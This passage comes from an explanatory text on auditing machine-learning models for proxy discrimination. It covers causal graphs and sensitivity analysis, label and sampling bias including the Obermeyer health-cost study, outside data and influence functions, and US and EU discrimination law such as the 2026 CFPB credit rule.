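The term "direct" can be misleading in other datasets too. Plečko and Bareinboim analysed 2018 US census data on government employees, in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimated a direct effect of about $9,980 and took it as evidence of disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating people worse because of a protected attribute. But this estimate includes any effect of sex that passes through factors missing from the data, such as career breaks, so it does not prove that anyone who set pay considered an employee's sex.

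The same split into direct, indirect and spurious parts can describe generative models. An ordinary classifier replaces only the last step, the decision, but a generative model may also produce details such as the person's education or job. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore compares the gap in a model's output with the gap in the real world, and divides the difference into these three parts.

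### When the graph is wrong

All these methods start from an assumed graph. *Causal discovery* algorithms try to learn the graph from the data instead, by testing which variables become unrelated once others are held fixed. But if the data contain only group and district, the two religion graphs fit equally well, and so does a graph with an arrow from district to group. More variables can rule out some graphs, but the tests make mistakes when data are limited. Cornia and Mooij, whom Kilbertus and colleagues cite, showed that if a test misses a real relationship, the error in an estimated causal effect can be arbitrarily large. *Causal Humility* (2026) cites a recent comparison of discovery methods by Nagesh and colleagues, in which the choice of graph affected the conclusions about fairness.

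Some newer methods need a less detailed graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) presents one that requires only a graph of clusters of variables. The auditor doesn't have to decide how variables in the same cluster, such as income and savings, affect each other, but an arrow between clusters can still be wrong. In tests on artificial data with 30 variables, the method kept unfairness low whether the variables formed 5, 10 or 15 clusters. Kusner and colleagues mention another option, writing down several competing graphs and training a model that is approximately fair under all of them.

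Hidden causes are a problem even when every arrow between the recorded variables is right. In the earlier table of default rates, members of G defaulted 10 percentage points more often in both districts. A hidden factor that raises a person's chance of default by 20 points, such as having no family to borrow from, would explain the entire gap if it were 50 points more common in G than among similar applicants outside it. If it raised the chance by 40 points, a difference of 25 points would be enough.

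*Sensitivity analysis* makes this kind of calculation systematic. The auditor chooses a maximum strength for the hidden causes and calculates the range of effects compatible with the data, as *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) explains. If the maximum is zero, the range shrinks to a single number. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) developed tools that measure how unfair a supposedly counterfactually fair model becomes as hidden causes get stronger. He tested them on the law school data and a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service.

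*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) turns such a range into a rule for compliance. In one test case, the lower end of the range was about 0.21, above the limit of 0.05, even with the strongest hidden causes the researchers tried. This is much better evidence than a single estimate. But the strength of the hidden causes can't be measured from the data, so a company and its critics could still disagree about how strong they could realistically be.

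Some disagreements would remain even with more data. *Causal Humility* points out that a variable may be a legitimate mediator on one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage on another. Two people could agree on every arrow in the Berkeley graph and still disagree about whether department choice was the applicants' own decision or the result of schools that steered girls away from science.

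### Whether race can be a cause

A more basic objection is that an analyst cannot change a person's race while holding the rest of their life fixed. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes this argument in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). On this view, race is a social category that gets its meaning from history, institutions and the way people treat each other. An analyst who holds neighbourhood, schooling and wealth fixed and then "changes" race has already removed much of what makes race matter, and is changing little more than skin colour.

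Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow from sex to department choice implies that the choice is a separate effect of sex. But expectations about what women study may be part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, rather than an effect of being one. Similarly, having three sides is part of being a triangle, not a cause of it, and nobody could change the number of sides and still have a triangle. If sex and department choice are related this way, the direct and indirect effects in the Berkeley example have no clear meaning. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that researchers should at least state what they take a social category to be before asking what would happen if it were different.

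Kusner and colleagues reply that changing a person's race is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making all of them together is not. For example, researchers can change the race an employer perceives by randomising the names on job applications. Plečko and Bareinboim say that nobody intends to change anyone's race literally, and that the quantity is well defined given a causal model. That is true, but it does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object to the model itself.

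Kilbertus and colleagues avoid part of the problem by intervening on proxies, because changing a person's name or district has a much clearer meaning than changing their race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes keeping the protected attribute unchanged and identifying which different starting conditions could have led to a different outcome for the same person. On the law school data, this approach could lead to different judgments of models than Kusner and colleagues' criterion.

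The objection is most serious for counterfactual fairness, which requires modelling a complete alternative life for each person. It matters less for a decomposition, because someone who rejects the causal interpretation can still read the direct part as an adjusted difference between groups. It hardly affects the calculation for the North district, since people do move house. But the auditor still needs a view about how race and district are connected to call that calculation a test for racial discrimination.

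## Tracing bias to labels, sampling and outside data

When an audit finds that a model disadvantages a group, the right repair depends on how the disparity got into the data. Deleting a proxy may do little good if the recorded outcomes are wrong, and correcting the outcomes won't help if a data vendor has mixed up two people with the same name. Bias can enter when an organisation chooses whose records to include, when somebody records the outcome, when a developer picks the features, and when a company adds outside data.

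The loan example shows how sampling can introduce bias. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. This lender refused everyone in the North district and approved everyone else, so the training data for its next model will contain 60 members of group G and 560 other people. G makes up 30% of applicants but only 10% of these records, and none of the records are from North. Similarly, a medical model trained mainly at specialist city hospitals may do badly in rural clinics, where patients have different conditions (*Toward equitable digital health*).

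*Label bias* is error in the recorded outcome that affects one group more than others. Crime data are a common example. Police patrol poorer neighbourhoods more heavily and make more arrests there, so a model trained to predict arrests partly learns where police patrol.

The choice of features can bias a model even when the labels are correct. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. The model may therefore work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

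*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses a generalisation of Shapley values to divide a gap among the features that contribute to it. In census income data, it traced the gender gap to marital status, a well-known proxy, and also to age and hours worked. An auditor who looked only for features that reveal gender might have missed the last two.

### Missing people and wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues compared two of these causes by altering datasets. They used seven datasets, one of them twice, with a different protected attribute each time. In some experiments they deleted part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered records.

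Their main measure was the gap in *true positive rates*. A group's true positive rate is the share of its favourably labelled members whom the model also classifies favourably. Equal opportunity requires a gap of zero. The table gives the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's, averaged over ten runs. The models are logistic regressions, except on the two image datasets, where they are neural networks. Proxy strength is the AUC from the predict-the-attribute test.

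| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | Unaltered | Group removed | 20% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, women | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, dark skin | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
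| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas, Black defendants | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables employment, non-white people | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing the whole group changed the gap by no more than 0.07 in seven of the eight tests, and in some of them the gap shrank. The exception was women in the Adult data, where the gap was only 0.09 after the researchers had removed 80% of the women but rose to 0.21 when they removed the rest. One possible reason is that the relationship column for men contains thousands of "Husbands" but almost no "Wives", so a model trained only on men can't learn that wives also tend to live in high-income households.

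Flipping labels did much more damage. With every favourable label flipped, the Adult model identified 60% of the men with high incomes but only 5% of the women. The two problems also interact. In six of the eight tests with 20% of the labels wrong, leaving the group out of training altogether gave a smaller gap than including it. The improvement exceeded the variation between runs only for unmarried people in the Adult data, so these results are weak evidence that excluding a group helps, but better evidence that adding more people with unreliable labels may not help.

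The finding about missing people applies to datasets where patterns learned from one group mostly hold for the other. It would not apply to a speech recogniser for a dialect absent from the training data. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the finding as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend that organisations with only a little high-quality data about a disadvantaged group use that data for testing rather than training.

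The test labels may also be biased. The researchers call their test sets unbiased, meaning only that they had not altered them. If the Compas labels reflect uneven policing, for example, the baseline gap of 0.17 is measured against biased outcomes.

### Why proxies make label errors worse

Label flips did the most harm where proxies were strong. To see why, suppose our lender once lent to all 1,000 applicants, and 90% repaid in each group and each district. But its staff wrongly recorded half of the good borrowers in G as defaulters, perhaps because they treated late payments from G more harshly.

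| | North | Elsewhere | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded repayment rate | 62% | 86% | 76.5% |

The lender now trains a model and approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 70%. If the model can use district, it predicts 62% for North and 86% elsewhere, so the lender approves 80% of the good borrowers outside G but only 20% of those in G. If the model has no feature related to G, it predicts 76.5% for everyone, and the lender approves them all. The label errors are still in the data, but without a feature related to G, the model spreads their effect evenly across borrowers.

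Spreading the errors evenly can be harmful. If the lender required an 80% chance of repaying, the model without district would refuse everyone. Something similar happened with Compas, where proxies for race were weak. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped every favourable label for Black defendants, the true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white ones. The gap hardly changed, so an auditor who monitored only the gap would have missed that the model had become far worse for both groups.

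The eight tests differ in many ways besides proxy strength, so the researchers also varied proxy strength within a dataset by repeatedly removing the feature most correlated with the protected attribute and retraining the model. As the proxies weakened, flipped labels had less effect on the gap, especially for women in the Adult data. This supports the explanation, but removing features also removes information about the outcome, which could account for part of the change.

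### A profile of the biases in a dataset

Ceccon and colleagues combine three measures into what they call a *Data Bias Profile*, which an organisation can calculate without any cleaner data to compare against:

- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's. In the loan example it is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.
- **Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. It measures how much better a model separates favourable from unfavourable labels when the advantaged group holds the favourable ones.
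- **Proxy strength** is the same AUC as in the table above.

The second measure needs more explanation. If A is the advantaged group and D the disadvantaged one, then

separation difference = ½ × [(x_A − x_D) + (AUC_A − AUC_D)]

Here x_A is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random member of A who has a favourable label than to a random member of D who has an unfavourable one, and x_D is the same probability with the groups swapped. AUC_A and AUC_D are the model's AUCs within each group.

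For the model that uses district and the lender's faulty records, x_A is 0.80 and x_D is 0.20, counting ties as half. Within each group, district is unrelated to the recorded outcome, so both AUCs are 0.5 and the separation difference is ½ × 0.60 = 0.30. With correct labels, the model would give everyone the same score, and the measure would be zero.

When the researchers injected one type of bias into the data, the measure designed for it responded and the others stayed fairly stable. The main exception was Compas, where the separation difference hardly rose as they flipped more labels. The profile also helped predict which repairs would work. Removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness for unmarried people in the Adult data, where proxies were strong, but barely changed the Folktables results.

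However, a high separation difference does not prove that the labels are wrong. If the lender's records were accurate and members of G really had repaid half as often as other people, every number in the calculation would be the same. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from data that accurately reflect a difference between groups. They also set no thresholds for a worrying score, consider only two groups at a time, and leave out other problems, such as errors in the features. An organisation can use the profile to compare datasets or decide where to look first, but it has to check the labels another way. The researchers suggest trying several possible outcomes as labels.

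### When cost stands in for health

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained the tool to predict their medical costs, leaving race out of the inputs.

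The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

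The tool looked fair when judged by its label, cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score). But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. Because past costs were among the inputs, the tool could reproduce the lower spending without a race column.

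To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which a real model would have to predict. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way, changing only the label, and examined the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

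| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs found | Share of active chronic conditions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label almost doubled the share of Black patients, while the models differed much less in how well they predicted each outcome. Human review helped far less. Doctors considered patients with scores above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random within each level of risk.

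The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the developer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and training method stayed the same, so a search for proxies among the features would not have led to this fix.

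### What comes in with outside data

Companies often add data from a census, credit bureau or consumer data vendor, matching it to their own records by name or address. This can introduce new proxies and errors.

Census figures usually describe areas, so everyone in an area gets the same value. If the lender deletes the district column but adds each district's average income, the new column separates North from elsewhere just as well. The problem remains with smaller areas, because a precise figure such as $43,217 may belong to only one area.

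Area averages can also be wrong for the people they are attached to. Suppose loan applicants earn $50,000 on average in both groups and both districts, but North has many pensioners who never apply for loans. Their incomes lower North's average to $40,000, while the other district's average is $50,000. Because 80% of G and 20% of other applicants live in North, the new column shows average incomes of $42,000 for G and $48,000 for everyone else, a $6,000 difference that does not exist in the applicants' actual incomes.

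Matching by name and address can also introduce a proxy for G. Suppose the lender can't find a credit file for 20% of G and 5% of other applicants, perhaps because members of G move house more often. A missing file then has a Bayes factor of 4 for membership of G, the same as living in North. A model that treats a missing file as a sign of risk would be using this proxy.

False matches are harder to notice. They can be more common in a group where many members share a few surnames. Suppose 2% of people in both groups have a court judgment for debt. If loose matching wrongly attaches somebody else's judgment to another 4% of G and 1% of the others, the data will show judgments for 6% of G and 3% of the others. Stricter matching rules reduce false matches but leave more people without a file, so an auditor should compare the rates of false and missed matches by group.

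Some purchased data have no clear origin. A vendor might sell a "lifestyle score" without disclosing its inputs. A lender can still measure how much the score reveals about race. But if the score is a strong proxy, the lender can't tell whether the vendor used neighbourhoods, shopping habits or an estimate of race. It can only drop the score or press the vendor for details.

### Colorado's rules for insurers

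Insurers use outside data heavily, and Colorado regulates how they use it. A 2021 law, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*, prohibits insurers from using such data to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and several other traits. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers how insurers must manage the data. It originally applied only to life insurers, but since October 2025 has also covered private car insurance and health benefit plans.

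The regulation defines outside data broadly, to include credit scores, social media habits, location, purchases, home ownership, education, court records and biometric data, as well as any risk score derived from them. For car insurers, the definition also includes telematics (data from devices that record how somebody drives). For health insurers, it excludes medical records. For life insurers, it includes occupation, unless the job is directly related to illness or death.

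An insurer has to keep an up-to-date inventory of these sources and the models that use them, with version numbers, purposes and outputs. It must also document how it chooses vendors and have procedures to ensure that the data are credible, relevant and suitable for their purpose. The insurer remains responsible for data it buys, although a vendor may send documents directly to the regulator, which lets it keep its methods secret from the insurer. The inventory would also help an auditor trace a sudden change in a disparity to a new version of a vendor's file.

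Insurers must document where their data come from, but the rules on testing the data are much less complete. The regulation requires controls to determine whether outside data may cause unfair discrimination by race, though the law covers more traits. Insurers are supposed to test for this discrimination with methods the regulator specifies, but five years after the law passed, the regulator has not specified any. Its 2023 draft for life insurers, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, covered estimating applicants' race and testing approvals, premiums and individual variables, but the regulator has not adopted it. A bulletin reissued in June 2026 therefore excuses all three types of insurer from describing such tests in their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

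### Tracing a gap to particular records

An auditor can also work backwards from a disparity to the training records behind it, and it helps to narrow the search first. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) presents ExDis, a system that finds the parts of a dataset where a gap between two groups is widest or reversed, and factors that help cause the gap there.

The most direct way to measure a record's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every record would take far too long, so researchers use *influence functions* to estimate the answer. For a record z and a person j, the approximation is

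change in the model's parameters ≈ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

change in the error for person j ≈ ∇L(j) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The parameters are the numbers that the model learned. The gradient, ∇L(z), gives the direction in which changing them raises the loss on record z fastest, and how fast it rises. H describes how sharply the total loss over all the records rises as the parameters move away from their learned values. If the gradient is large and the total loss rises only slowly in that direction, deleting z will change the parameters a lot.

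*IFFair* (2025) applies this to fairness by adding up a record's effects on everyone in each group. A record might reduce errors for men, for example, while increasing them for women. The method then reweights the records to reduce the disparity, so the developer doesn't have to delete any of them.

Adding up the effects of deleting individual records can give a misleading estimate of the effect of deleting them all. The lender's model predicts that 61.6% of people in North will repay, based on 380 records, of which 108 wrongly show a default. Deleting one of these 108 raises the prediction by about 0.16 percentage points. Multiplying by 108 suggests that deleting them all would raise it by 17.5 points, to 79%, but retraining without them gives 234/272, or 86%. Each deletion leaves fewer records, so the next one raises the prediction more.

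The sum is also too low when many records repeat the same information, because deleting any one of them changes little while the others remain. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a correction for each pair of records in a group, and its estimates were substantially better than those of earlier influence methods. The paper also notes that choosing the records with the largest individual influence tends to select near-duplicates. An auditor who reviewed only the top 50 might therefore see the same problem repeatedly and miss others.

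Another approach estimates the effect of a whole group of records at once. *GUDA* (2026) defines this effect as the difference between a model trained on all the data and one trained without the group. Instead of retraining, it uses *unlearning*, which adjusts a finished model to behave as if it had been trained without those records. The researchers developed the method for image generators, with groups such as artistic styles, but a lender could also use the definition to compare records from different branches or vendors.

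When labels are wrong, correcting them is a better test than deleting the records. If the lender corrected the 108 labels, the model would predict the true rate of 90%. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes a method that changes a small number of training labels and checks whether the prediction for a particular person changes. If it does, label bias could have decided that person's case, even if the model looks fair on average.

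None of these methods shows whether an influential label is wrong. The lender's records show 146 defaults in North, of which 38 are real. Its model uses only district, so all 146 records have the same influence. To find the 108 errors, somebody has to compare the records with the borrowers' actual payments.

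## What the law counts as proxy discrimination

Suppose an auditor has shown that district reveals membership of group G and that the lender's model relies on district. Whether the lender has broken the law depends on where it operates and what it sells. For many kinds of credit in the United States, it now also depends on why the lender used district.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

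*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. It includes rules that openly use the attribute and neutral-looking rules that someone adopted to exclude a group. Few people write down such a motive, so plaintiffs usually have to infer it from evidence such as the history of the rule or an implausible excuse for it.

*Disparate impact* does not require a motive. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company could not show that they had anything to do with performance. Congress later wrote the test into employment law, with three stages:

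1. The plaintiff identifies a practice and shows that it disadvantages a protected group.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with *business necessity*.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a *less discriminatory alternative* that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

For the first stage, many employers use the *four-fifths rule* from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate, and agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The lender that refuses everyone in North has a ratio of 0.25, so it would fail.

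The rule is easy to apply but can mislead. If an employer hires 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.67, which fails, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.83, which passes. If a large employer hires 7,500 of 10,000 women and 8,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.94, which passes, although the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Guidelines allow for both problems by letting agencies consider sample size and statistical significance. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a bank approves 95% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, but the bank rejects people in the first group 2.5 times as often.

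The loan example also shows how the third stage works. Suppose the lender proves that people in North default more often. A plaintiff's expert then trains a model on income and repayment history. This model approves the same number of applicants, 620, with no more defaults. It approves 150 of the 300 members of G and 470 of the 700 others, which raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.74. This is still below four-fifths, but an alternative only has to be less discriminatory.

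### The 2026 credit rule

From 1977, Regulation B applied a version of this test, called the *effects test*, to credit. A practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disproportionate effect.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which was published on 22 April 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 21,620) and took effect on 21 July. The CFPB now reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting only disparate treatment. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected attribute.

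This makes the definition of a proxy decisive. Under the effects test, the disparity was enough to make the lender justify its rule, and a court did not have to decide whether district was a proxy for G. Now the disparity is at most evidence, and the case depends on whether district is a proxy for G and whether somebody meant it to be. Of the relations that Tschantz separates, capacity and use are no longer enough. The plaintiff has to show something like capacity-induced use, and that the lender intended it. In the loan example, the data could not reveal this.

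If a manager asks for a variable that will keep members of G out, the lender has clearly broken the rule. If a training algorithm instead gives weight to district because it predicts default, and nobody looks into why, then no one intended to exclude members of G. The lender therefore appears to comply with the CFPB's reading, however large the disparity and even if district predicts default only because it tracks G.

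The hardest case is a lender that learns from an audit that half of district's apparent effect comes from its association with G, but keeps using district because it is profitable. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent requires acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, the lender's knowledge would not prove intent, although a plaintiff would use the audit report as evidence. That risk gives lenders a reason not to test their models. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

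The word "advantaging" may also cause trouble for lenders that try to reduce a disparity. A lender that added a variable specifically to approve more members of G might be using an intentional proxy, even if the variable also predicted repayment.

### Arguments over the credit rule

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. The agency's main argument rests on the wording of the credit statute, which only prohibits discriminating "on the basis of" protected attributes. The Fair Housing Act also prohibits making a home "otherwise unavailable", a phrase about consequences. That phrase was a large part of why the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act covers disparate impact. Employment law has a similar phrase about actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker.

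Critics reply that the part of the Fair Housing Act covering home loans has no such phrase, yet the Court applied disparate impact to it too. The CFPB answers that this part contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only disparate treatment, whereas the credit statute's exemptions all concern disparate treatment. Critics also note that courts setting punitive damages under the credit statute must consider how far a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that intent comes in degrees, down to reckless disregard of the law. This reading is possible, but a lender can recklessly ignore the law without meaning to treat any group worse.

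The statute's legislative history favours the critics more clearly. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide and stated that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB gives the report little weight because Congress did not put that guidance in the statute's text. The courts have not settled whether the statute covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts found that it does, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed that it does without deciding.

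Supporters of the rule also argue that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race when they design policies, which the statute is meant to prevent, and that it discourages new products. Opponents point out that the CFPB's proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this. They add that intent is very hard to prove when a complex model makes the decisions. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, warns about lenders' algorithms. The CFPB responds that disparate treatment still covers proxies and pretexts, and that any gap is Congress's choice. This response addresses managers who choose a proxy on purpose, but leaves out proxies that a model learns without anyone intending it.

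The alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026 in Washington, DC. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it remains in force, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The article also predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the CFPB may well win there. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

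### Housing and employment

The credit rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so a mortgage lender can still face a disparate impact claim under federal law. A company that offers only credit cards or personal loans generally faces one only under state law. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court required housing plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity, so a statistical gap alone is not enough.

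On 14 January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its regulation on disparate impact claims, which defines a discriminatory effect and sets out who has to prove what (HUD, 2026). The department does not claim that disparate impact is invalid, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). It would leave the question to the courts, which would still have to follow *Inclusive Communities*. In August, HUD also proposed removing disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. The Justice Department had already removed it from its funding rules in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

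In employment law, disparate impact is part of the statute, so only Congress or the courts can remove it, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can stop enforcing it and withdraw its guidance. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC planned to rescind parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action scheduled for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan reached the White House for review in October. Without the Guidelines, the four-fifths rule would lose its official source, but employees could still sue and their experts could still calculate the ratio.

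The Justice Department has gone further in a legal opinion that treats hiring procedures as "presumptively job-related". This would largely reverse the second stage of the test, in which the employer must prove that its practice is job-related. Former officials from the equal employment agencies object that the opinion relies on a solo concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the firefighters' case, and ignores the majority's solution, as the law firm Husch Blackwell explains. The majority held that an employer can take race into account to avoid a disparate impact only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable.

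### State laws

Several states have kept disparate impact or written proxies into their laws. Their definitions differ:

| State | What the law covers | Proxies and effects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Employers' use of AI | Prohibits AI that has a discriminatory effect, and the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California | Automated decisions in employment | Defines a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected attribute | In force since 1 October 2025 |
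| New Jersey | Employment, housing, credit and other fields | Sets out a disparate impact test without requiring intent | Adopted in December 2025; lenders are challenging it |
| Colorado | AI in important decisions, under a 2024 law | Defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differential impact | Legislature postponed it in 2025, to 30 June 2026 |

Illinois law names one proxy, zip codes, so it is easy to follow but also easy to avoid. An employer could replace zip codes with commuting distance, although it would still be liable if the result were discriminatory. California's definition is closer to the statistical idea of proxy capacity, but regulators did not specify how close a correlation has to be. The employer's reason for choosing a feature is also irrelevant under that definition, so the same column could be a proxy in a Californian hiring case and not in a federal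 credit case. Californian employers have more reason to test their systems, because courts can consider anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, when judging a claim.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers postponed it while under pressure to rewrite it, so any summary may be out of date and is worth checking against the current text. Colorado's separate rules for insurers are older.

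In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The objection is strongest against a lender that adjusts the scores of particular groups. It is weaker against a lender that trains several models without race, finds that two are equally accurate and chooses the one with the smaller gap between groups, because the same model is then applied to every applicant. But the lender has still used group data to choose the model, and the courts may have to decide whether that counts as an intention to advantage a group.

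That month the attorneys general of 14 states, including California and Illinois but not New Jersey or Colorado, published their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that federal agencies cannot rewrite civil rights statutes and that disparate impact helps expose hidden intentional discrimination. The guidance creates no new obligations, but companies can take it as notice that these states intend to keep bringing disparate impact cases.

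### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law has a similar pair of concepts but divides them differently. *Direct discrimination* is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The United Kingdom's Equality Act has the same structure.

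| | Is intent necessary? | How must the criterion relate to the attribute? | Can the organisation justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Yes, unless the rule uses the attribute openly | No fixed strength, but someone chose it because of the attribute | Rarely |
| US disparate impact | No | Its use causes a disparity | Yes |
| EU direct discrimination | No | It is the attribute itself or inextricably linked to it | Generally not, except for age |
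| EU indirect discrimination | No | Its use causes a particular disadvantage | Yes |

Because direct discrimination does not require intent, a model can discriminate directly even if nobody knew what it had learned. Weerts and colleagues argue that this makes direct discrimination claims attractive to claimants. A ride-hailing company whose face recognition fails more often for some racial groups could defend an indirect discrimination claim by arguing that it has no other way to keep passengers safe, but it could not use that defence against a direct discrimination claim.

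Pregnancy is the standard example of a proxy that is close enough to count. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination because only women can be refused a job for that reason, and it held this even though all the other candidates were women. The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), allowing an employer to exclude pregnancy from its disability insurance. Congress overturned that ruling two years later by defining sex discrimination to include pregnancy discrimination. The statistical relationship between pregnancy and sex was the same in both cases, but the courts disagreed about what kind of relationship mattered.

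Pregnancy is a local proxy for sex, and averages miss proxies of this kind. If 3% of the women in a dataset are pregnant, pregnancy status predicts sex with an AUC of only 0.515.

### How close is "inextricably linked"?

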